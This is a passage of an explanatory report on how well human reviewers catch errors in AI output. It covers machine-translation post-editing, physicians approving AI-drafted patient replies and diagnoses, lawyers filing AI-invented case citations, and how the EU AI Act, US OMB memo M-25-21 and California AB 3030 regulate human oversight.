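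The explanations helped people catch about as many unsafe translations as the table did, but they also led more people to abandon correct decisions. A newer language model than the experiment's Llama 3 would probably write more accurate explanations, but its wrong ones might also be more persuasive. Back-translation has a milder version of this problem. Ki and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it made users more confident without making their decisions more accurate.

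Neither experiment supports letting someone who can't read a translation sign off on it. They suggest a more limited role, in which a nurse could use a back-translation or a table of questions to decide which sheets most urgently need a bilingual reviewer, as long as the other sheets also go to one when the rule requires it.

### Why errors get through

Researchers have tested only some of the likely reasons why reviewers miss errors.

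Fluency is the best-supported explanation for missed errors, but the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues found that post-editors removed a much smaller share of major errors from the better drafts. Early reports also described trainees correcting fewer errors in fluent neural translations than in clumsier statistical ones. But a better system makes fewer errors as well as writing more smoothly, and the errors that remain are probably subtler. To isolate the effect of fluency, a researcher would have to plant the same errors in a smooth draft and a clumsy one.

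Post-editors may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but this is inferred from research on other tasks. Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for infrequent events, since the 1940s, when radar operators were missing signals late in a watch. In later laboratory tests, people searching images missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. Post-editing differs from watching a screen because the editor is constantly reading and making changes. But an editor who has corrected style for hours without finding a false statement may well stop expecting one.

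A post-editor may work for hours between critical errors. At 800 words an hour and 20 words a sentence, a post-editor gets through 40 sentences an hour. If 2% of sentences contain a critical error, one turns up about every 75 minutes. At 0.2%, one turns up every twelve and a half hours, which is longer than a working day. Sarti's team planted an error in roughly one segment in 25, and the drafts contained many other errors. None of these experiments tested post-editors at an error rate close to one in 500 sentences.

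A related worry is that reviewers gradually learn to accept whatever the software produces. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) looked for this in people who marked translation errors with the help of a quality-estimation system. The way they kept, removed and added marks gave no sign that they were becoming more compliant as they worked. This is reassuring for short annotation tasks in which errors are common, but it doesn't show how a court translator would behave after six months with a very accurate system.

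These experiments didn't test whether time pressure makes post-editors miss errors. Fischer and Läubli gave their translators 90 minutes for 150 segments, or 36 seconds per segment, and three of the ten didn't finish. Because everyone had the same limit, the results can't show whether more time would have helped. In *QE4PE*, faster translators did not improve the text any less than slower ones, but they were all working at their own speed, so this doesn't show what would happen if a manager halved the time allowed.

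The effect of paying by the word is also untested here. It gives a post-editor a reason to hurry, since someone who earns 6 cents a word makes $48 an hour at 800 words an hour and $96 at 1,600. The client can see the delivery date but not how carefully the post-editor read. One of the Dutch translators in *QE4PE* said that post-editing leaves you "less in touch with the texts" and is often poorly paid. An experiment could settle this fairly easily by paying one group by the hour and another by the word for the same documents.

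The last suspected cause is that post-editors don't always consult the source text. In *QE4PE*, for example, half of the unaided translators left in place a missing negation that only the English could reveal. *QE4PE* recorded keystrokes and editing times but not eye movements, so it is unclear whether they skipped the English sentence or read it and failed to notice the "no". An interface that made people read the source first could help only those who had skipped it.

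### When the machine makes ten times fewer errors

In the first worked example of the formula for residual errors, review reduced 200 critical errors in 10,000 sentences to 70. If the reviewer instead corrected 44% of the errors, the rate that Sarti's team measured, 112 would remain and the reviewer would add 10. Review would still be well worth having, because it would reduce the total from 200 to 122.

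Now suppose a better machine makes a critical error in only 0.2% of sentences, and the reviewer catches 40% of them:

R = 10,000 × 0.002 × (1 − 0.4) + 10,000 × 0.001 = 12 + 10 = 22

The machine made 20 critical errors. The reviewer corrected 8 and added 10, so readers get 22, two more than if nobody had reviewed the translation. Only one of the three rates used in this calculation is close to a measured value.

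| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's critical error rate (e) | 0.2% | Assumed |
| Detection rate (d) | 40% | Rounded down from 44%, measured on planted errors |
| New critical errors per sentence (a) | 0.1% | Assumed |

The nearest reference point for the error rate is an old one, the 2019 study of Google Translate cited by Mehandru and colleagues. It found potentially harmful errors in 2% of sentences in Spanish and 8% in Chinese. A rate of 0.2% would be a tenfold improvement on the Spanish figure. Today's best models may have achieved that in Spanish, but the institution would have to check, and it would be rash to assume the same for Somali.

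The detection rate could be too high because it comes from biomedical abstracts and social media posts with many errors, and rarer errors might be harder to find. It could also be too low, since the unaided translators did considerably better when the acronyms are left out.

The rate of new critical errors, a, is the least certain input, and the conclusion depends on it. None of these experiments counted new critical errors separately. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the two groups introduced 26 and 33 errors of all kinds into about 3,600 words of source text. At 25 words a sentence, that is roughly one new error in every five sentences. It seems possible that only about one in 200 of those errors is critical, which would make a 0.1%, but nobody has shown this.

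The German results give only modest support for the idea that reviewers will add fewer errors as drafts improve because they will change less. The best system made fewer than half as many major errors as the mid-ranked one, but post-editors still changed 68% of its passages, compared with 87% for the mid-ranked system. Any change can introduce an error, such as a dropped "not" or a mistyped dose.

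With these figures, review reduces critical errors only if the reviewer introduces fewer than 8 per 10,000 sentences. Halving the new errors from 10 to 5 would leave 17 errors in total, while raising the detection rate from 40% to 60%, about the gain from highlights in *QE4PE*, would leave 18. Telling reviewers to change only what is wrong costs nothing, and for a very accurate machine it could therefore help as much as giving them a tool for finding errors.

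The calculation counts only critical errors, so it leaves out reviewers' improvements to terminology and style. It also doesn't justify abandoning review where software still makes many errors, as it did in Vietnamese and Somali in the Seattle study.

An institution can replace the assumptions with its own figures. To measure detection, it could plant 100 critical errors in drafts over several months, count how many its reviewers correct, and remove the rest before anyone uses the text. If the reviewers corrected 44, the true detection rate would probably be between 34% and 54%. To measure the new errors reviewers introduce, a second translator could compare the draft with the final version wherever the reviewer made a change.

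A hospital that highlights possible errors for its reviewers should also test whether they rely on the highlights too much. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested this with people who mark errors in translations, by adding false marks to words in which no earlier annotator had found a fault. A post-editor who "corrects" such a word has changed a sentence that was already right.

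## Doctors and lawyers who approve AI drafts

Post-editors can check a translation against the original sentence, though they still miss some errors. Doctors and lawyers who approve AI drafts often have to look elsewhere for the facts or rely on their own judgment. In experiments, doctors approved many faulty drafts and often followed wrong advice. Some lawyers still file briefs that cite court decisions an AI system made up, although courts can fine them and they could find most of the fakes in minutes.

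### Replies to patients

Many US patients write to their doctors through an online portal. At more than 100 health systems, clinicians now have AI help with these messages, usually a draft reply that the clinician can edit, send or discard. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors review such drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 drafts in a simulated exercise. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

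- A typing error in the name of a medicine.
- Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug.

At most 35% of the physicians caught any given error, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. The unaided translators in the experiment by Sarti's team caught 44% of errors, but both samples are small, so doctors may not be worse than translators at catching errors.

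An edit is poor evidence of a careful review. For each error, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that monitored only how often its doctors edited drafts would count those edits as successful reviews.

Physicians could catch some of the errors by checking the reply against the patient's message, as a translator checks a translation against the source text. A physician who did this could have seen that the reply didn't account for the child's symptoms, yet only five of the 20 flagged the problem. To catch the error in the vaccination advice, however, a physician had to know that the guidance had changed.

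In a survey afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggested that seeing mostly good drafts had made the physicians less watchful. If so, physicians could be even less watchful in a real clinic, where far fewer than four drafts in 18 should contain a dangerous error. But they may take more care when a real patient will read the reply. The exercise can't show whether AI drafts make patients less safe overall, because it didn't measure how often the same physicians make mistakes in replies they write themselves.

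In practice, clinicians seem less willing to send drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Many felt the drafts had lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which also found that drafts could add editing work.

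This is only mildly reassuring, because clinicians who rewrite a draft to sound more like themselves may still leave a clinical error in it, as some physicians in Biro's study did.

### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Training is one possible remedy. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

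Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's unmodified recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group anyone was in.

| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
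|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors did not affect scores in those three, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the other three. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

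Bad advice still misled physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. An experiment with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, made that comparison. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice made people significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

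ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would give wrong advice less often. That matters a great deal to patients, but we can't infer from it how doctors respond when the advice is wrong, and they might trust a better model more.

#### Does experience protect doctors?

The clearest evidence on experience is older and comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

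| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the image correctly, but they still rated more than half of those images incorrectly. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept in a real product, so the percentages may not carry over to practice.

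A smaller study found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. With these false markings, the share of the affected scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

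Less experienced doctors also have the most to gain from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that has junior staff approve AI drafts because their time is cheaper is probably choosing the people most likely to accept a wrong draft.

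Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment. Doctors who approve finished drafts normally see the AI's answer first, which may also make them more likely to defer to it.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Experiments that plant errors in AI advice are designed to find failures, but most advice from a good system is right. The fairest way to judge people and AI working together is therefore by their average performance, and on that measure the results look better for people who use AI.

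Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Most involved older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a pipeline in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments with generative AI, and they reported its results in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Both analyses use a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

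M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, S is the pooled standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), and J is a small correction for experiments with few participants. A positive g means people working with AI did better than whatever the experimenters compared them with.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
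| People with AI against the better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. That substantial benefit is a good argument against banning AI from professional work. But the second row shows that, on average, the person and the AI together did worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone.

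The first row is relevant to a clinic deciding whether to give its doctors an AI assistant. A lawmaker deciding whether to require human sign-off needs to know whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. The second row is closer to that comparison but doesn't match it exactly, because in some experiments the person was stronger than the machine.

Other reasons for caution are that only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a test of AI alone, and that results varied greatly between experiments. Average scores can also hide rare disasters. A reviewer who makes many drafts slightly worse but stops one fatal dose might lower the average and still be worth paying for.

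Findings in medicine are similar to those of the general analysis. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, though the model did well by itself. Later trials have found some gains. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a modest improvement in one, and suggests that the benefits may be larger when physicians have AI training or when the AI is built into a collaborative workflow.

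Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a doctor or nurse could read the patient's message and mark whether it needs urgent attention before seeing the draft. They have to read the message anyway, so this would take little extra time. This step might have caught the blood clot and the ketoacidosis in Biro's exercise, though not the outdated vaccine advice.

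AI support can also speed up review while reducing one kind of error and increasing another. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, it cut the average time for two radiologists to read an examination from 21 seconds to 13. The readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they flagged) fell by 7%, while their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose by 28%. A screening programme might accept that, depending on how it weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

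### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions, with plausible names and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

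The lawyers couldn't blame the software, because lawyers who sign a filing are already responsible for its contents. In *Farris*, a 2026 case in which a lawyer had used a Westlaw research tool, a federal appeals court stressed that these duties "apply no matter the tools attorneys use" (quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list of such cases. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. His count for each quarter has fallen this year:

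| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to about November 23 | 117 |

At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more of the recent cases, but a delay in counting probably doesn't explain all of the 19% drop between the first and third quarters. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools.

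Earlier research gave less reason to expect this. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o. But models have improved a lot since GPT-5.1, and lawyers may have learned from seeing others fined.

#### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It can't include fakes that nobody noticed, so the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger, as Charlotin notes.

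Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded it on October 12 and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. We can learn little about professional sign-off from the people representing themselves, because no professional signed off in those cases. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, so even after the recent decline they are still above the 2025 level.

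The more serious gap is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count can't show what share of them contain a fake. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* roughly estimates a rate by comparing 955 US entries with about 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, which gives one documented case in about 41,000. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million cases also include all those in which nobody used AI, which makes the rate look even lower. Charlotin doesn't think the number of cases is large, all things considered, and he may be right, but his list can't prove it.

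Researchers have better data on invented citations in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Courts could run a smaller version of this check. If an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen briefs found invented citations in five, the true share of briefs containing them would probably be between 0.2% and 1.2%.

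### Orders to certify the checking

Judges responded to the first fakes by asking for another signature. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued the first such order on May 30, 2023, according to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* The order required everyone appearing before him to file a certificate about their use of generative AI. Other orders followed, with different wording. Yeary (2026), on a blog for product-liability lawyers, describes a Pennsylvania judge's order requiring parties to confirm that they have checked everything AI wrote for them, including citations.

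Nobody appears to have published a measurement of these orders' effects, but critics think they achieve little. Legaltech News' *Why Aren't Judicial Standing Orders Preventing Fake AI Case Citations?* (2025) said the orders were often too ambiguous and broad. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argued that the patchwork of orders had done little to stop fake citations and that the country needed a single, stronger rule.

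A federal court district in southern Texas issued an order in May 2025 warning people against using AI without checking it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a lawyer sanctioned there over a brief that cited only one real case, which the other side's lawyer had supplied. Failures like this are easy to find, but they can't show how many lawyers the order persuaded to check.

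A proper test would compare courts before and after they adopted an order with similar courts that never did. But a judge who issues an order may also look harder for fakes, so the number of documented cases could rise even as the number of fakes fell. Random audits would avoid this problem.

Courts disagree about whether lawyers need to certify their filings. An Illinois magistrate judge withdrew his order on AI after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate from everyone and decided against it. The appeals court for the western states made one sanctioned law firm certify its filings for two years, Vaquill reports. Texas has proposed a rule for its state courts under which anyone who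 signs a filing vouches that its citations and quotations aren't fabricated.

The case against a general certificate is that it repeats a promise lawyers already make. It may warn a lawyer who doesn't know that AI invents cases, but by 2026 there are probably few of those left. Some lawyers keep citing fake cases even after a court has caught them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in April 2026 Alabama's supreme court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised that it wouldn't happen again and then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations. The lawyer submitted many of them after he had been alerted to the problem, and he told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate.

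A certificate might be more useful if it had to include specific facts, as a translator's certificate in an immigration case could. A lawyer could state who looked up each cited decision, in which database and on what date. Such a statement is harder to sign without thinking, and a court could verify it afterward.

### What carries over from translation

The three kinds of work differ from translation in what the reviewer can compare the draft with and how much effort a real check takes. The table's entries are judgments, except for the first figure, which is the post-editing cost Liu and colleagues assumed.

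| What the reviewer checks | Material to check against | Can one reviewer settle it? | Time compared with doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translation | The source text | Yes, if they read both languages | About 60% |
| A reply to a patient | The patient's message, the medical record and current guidance | Usually | Close to 100% if they open the record, very little if they skim |
| A diagnosis | The patient's symptoms and test results | Often not, without more tests | Close to 100% |
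| Whether a cited case exists | A legal database | Yes, and so can software | A minute or two, against hours of research |
| Whether the case supports the argument | The text of the decision | Yes, with legal training | Perhaps 15 minutes per case |

Patient messages are the closest match to translation. The draft is fluent and usually right, the reviewer often has the text that would reveal an error, and in experiments reviewers missed more than half of the planted errors. It seems reasonable to expect the other lessons from translation to apply too, including the warning that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Nobody has yet counted the errors that doctors introduce when they edit a draft, so we can't yet calculate when review would do more harm than good.

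Diagnosis is less like translation. A reviewer has no original to compare a diagnosis with, and a thorough check means working through the case again. People are also more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. So doctors would probably be worse at catching wrong diagnoses than the translation experiments suggest. Those experiments would also be hard to repeat in a working hospital, because it may take weeks to learn which diagnoses were wrong, and for some patients nobody will ever find out.

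Invented citations are the odd case, because anyone who looks one up will almost certainly discover that it is fake. It helps to split the detection rate into two parts:

d = c × s

Here c is the share of errors that the reviewer checks, and s is the share of those that the check exposes. Suppose a lawyer looks up 60% of the citations in a draft, and a search exposes 99% of the fakes. The detection rate is then 59%, and it would rise to 99% if the lawyer looked up every citation. Now suppose a doctor reads every word of every draft reply but notices only 35% of the errors. The detection rate is then 35%, and a promise to read the drafts would not raise it, because the doctor already reads them.

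Certificates and fines can therefore work only on c. They make some sense for lawyers, but much less for doctors, who need more time, better information or a different division of the work. Time also limits c. Looking up 30 citations at two minutes each takes an hour, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. It also cites research in which service workers' main reason for not checking AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. In court, the other side's lawyers are paid to pay attention and often report fake citations, but a patient has no one to check the doctor's reply for mistakes.

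Software can take over the simplest part of the lawyer's check, which is confirming that the cited cases exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) introduces a test for automatic citation checkers, made from excerpts of legal briefs with fake citations added. If such a checker is reliable, a court could run it on every filing as it arrives and catch invented cases even if the lawyer hadn't looked for them.

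Real cases that don't support the argument are harder to catch than invented ones. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented decisions alongside ten invented ones. To find a misrepresented decision, someone has to read it and decide whether the brief describes it fairly, and a confident summary in the draft may influence that reading. At 15 minutes each, reading 30 decisions would take seven and a half hours. As models stop inventing cases, misrepresented ones will probably make up more of the remaining errors, and lawyers' reviews will start to have the same weakness as doctors'.

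## Human oversight in AI law

Doctors and lawyers are already professionally responsible for the AI drafts they approve. Newer laws require human review of AI more widely, including in public agencies. These laws raise the same questions as the translation rules: what triggers review, who may do it, what the reviewer has to examine, how much time they get, what records are kept, who is liable and when the duty ends.

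The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these laws. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide on benefits, asylum claims or job applications. Article 14 is about how developers build these systems, and Article 26 is about the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers.

### A duty to remain aware

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

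Article 14 names automation bias directly, which is unusual for a law, but knowing about the bias may not protect people from it. Wrong advice still lowered the scores of the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors, so a developer could arguably satisfy the provision on automation bias with training material and an on-screen warning.

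The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The article does not define competence, whereas HHS's definition of a qualified translator lists skills that a hospital can check. Requiring authority improves on the translation rules, though, because a reviewer who spots a wrong decision can do little if only a manager can change it. Support could include enough time for review, but the article sets no minimum.

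Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs may record the system's output but not the reviewer's changes, and an appeal against a benefits decision can easily take longer than six months.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), but if they make the same mistakes, the share could be as high as 40%. Checking separately helps because someone who sees a colleague's answer may simply agree with it. However, two people will also reject more true matches than one would. If each wrongly rejects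 5%, together they would reject nearly 10%.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police and border authorities are probably the main users of this software, so the exception could cover many of the cases where a false match does the most damage.

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and asylum decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Draft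 Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### Is translation only preparatory?

The Act exempts a system from the high-risk rules if it performs only a preparatory task, on the theory that such tasks have very little effect on the decision that follows. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* lists the "translation of initial documents" as one example.

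The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) extend this to asylum interviews. Software that only transcribes interviews, translates the transcripts or summarises them neutrally would be exempt. Software that looks for discrepancies between an applicant's statements, to help officials examine the claim, would be high-risk.

That distinction is hard to defend. In the Afghan case, the translation itself created the discrepancy, reportedly by changing "I" to "we". An official who can't read Pashto knows the applicant's words only through the translation, so a translation error can affect the decision as much as an error in the software that compares statements.

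Under the draft guidelines, a system doesn't qualify for the exemption if it introduces "elements not contained in the applicant's statements". But the classification depends on what the developer intends the system to do, so a system probably wouldn't lose the exemption over an accidental mistranslation. The developer of an exempt system has to document why it is exempt and register it, but the Act's duties on oversight and logs don't apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the scope of the exemption.

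The European Commission is firmer about human sign-off. A developer can't take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring that a person be involved. But the category leaves out the tools that lawyers use to prepare filings, so these rules won't reduce the number of invented citations. It also leaves out court chatbots that tell the public about deadlines, a kind of tool Ohio lets its courts use with a disclaimer.

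### The US budget office's memo

In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, took nearly the opposite view of official translation in memorandum M-25-21. The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when the responses are legally binding or when the exchange "directly informs an agency decision or action".

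A machine-translated asylum interview would therefore normally count as high-impact in the United States but as preparatory in the EU. A translated letter denying benefits would probably count as high-impact in the US too, because it is legally binding. A federal version of Virginia's vaccine page probably wouldn't, because no agency bases decisions on the page, although a reader might.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train and assess the staff who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to document these practices and must stop using any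 high-impact AI that doesn't comply. These requirements are far more specific than the Justice Department's later advice to consider "responsible use" of machine translation, but they don't require a reviewer who reads both languages.

Agencies can avoid the required practices in three ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the officer must renew the waiver every year and the agency must publish a summary of it. Limited pilots are exempt. An official can also document that a particular use isn't high-impact.

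As in the EU, human oversight doesn't settle that question by itself. But OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, describes a way to avoid the label. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, OPM generally no longer regards the AI's output as a principal basis for the decision. This makes sense if the official really does the work again, but it could also tempt an agency to describe a quick approval as independent review. An official who can't read a translation's source text can't independently review the translation.

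### Review instead of a warning

Two laws already in force let human review replace telling people about AI. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose when AI generated or altered it. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

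In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) defined human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. They must at least check the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by other software isn't enough. The exception to the disclosure rule lapses if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off. HHS left "review" undefined, so the European definition is more useful. Organisations that break the rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

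The European Commission gives an AI-supported translation that a person has reviewed as an example of text that qualifies for the exception, which implies that an unreviewed one may need a label. *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, includes public health and public administration among the topics covered. A European health department that let software translate its vaccine page, as Virginia's did, would probably have to disclose that. It is less clear whether a reviewer must compare the translation with the original. Someone who only checked the facts on the translated page could easily miss a sentence that the software had left out.

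California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, has a similar structure. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. They don't have to do either if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

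The exemption makes sense only if review makes the warning unnecessary. Each planted error in Biro's exercise got past most of the physicians. A patient who receives such a reply after review also loses the instructions for reaching a person, which would have taken almost no effort to keep.

AB 3030 also fits translation badly. If a language model translates a discharge sheet, the federal rule requires a qualified translator to review it, but a translator usually isn't a health care provider. A California hospital might therefore still need the disclaimer after a proper bilingual review. A provider's review would remove that requirement, but a doctor who can't read Somali can't meaningfully review a Somali translation.

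| Question | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI Act, Article 50(4) | M-25-21 | AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A high-risk use | Publishing public-interest text without disclosure | A high-impact use | Sending an AI health message without a disclaimer |
| Who is qualified? | A competent, trained person with authority | Someone with relevant knowledge, or an editor | Trained staff | A licensed or certified provider |
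| What must they examine? | Enough to interpret and override the output | The substance, including the facts | Not specified | The message |
| How much time do they get? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| What is on record? | System logs, for at least six months | Contact details of whoever is responsible | Tests, impact assessments and waivers | Nothing specific |
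| Who is liable? | The developer and the deployer | The publisher | The agency, which must stop using the AI | The facility or doctor, through licensing bodies |
| When does the duty end? | If the EU removes the use from its list | No end date | With a waiver or a finding that the use isn't high-impact | No end date |

None of these laws sets a minimum detection rate for reviewers. Unlike the EU's patent regulation, they also have no provision for ending the duty once the software passes a quality test.

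### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is the best-known critic of such laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some emphasised officials' discretion to overrule it, and others required a "meaningful" human role.

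Green argues that these policies let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them, although research suggests that people can't do this effectively. They follow bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling the two apart. The oversight therefore gives little protection but makes the algorithm seem acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

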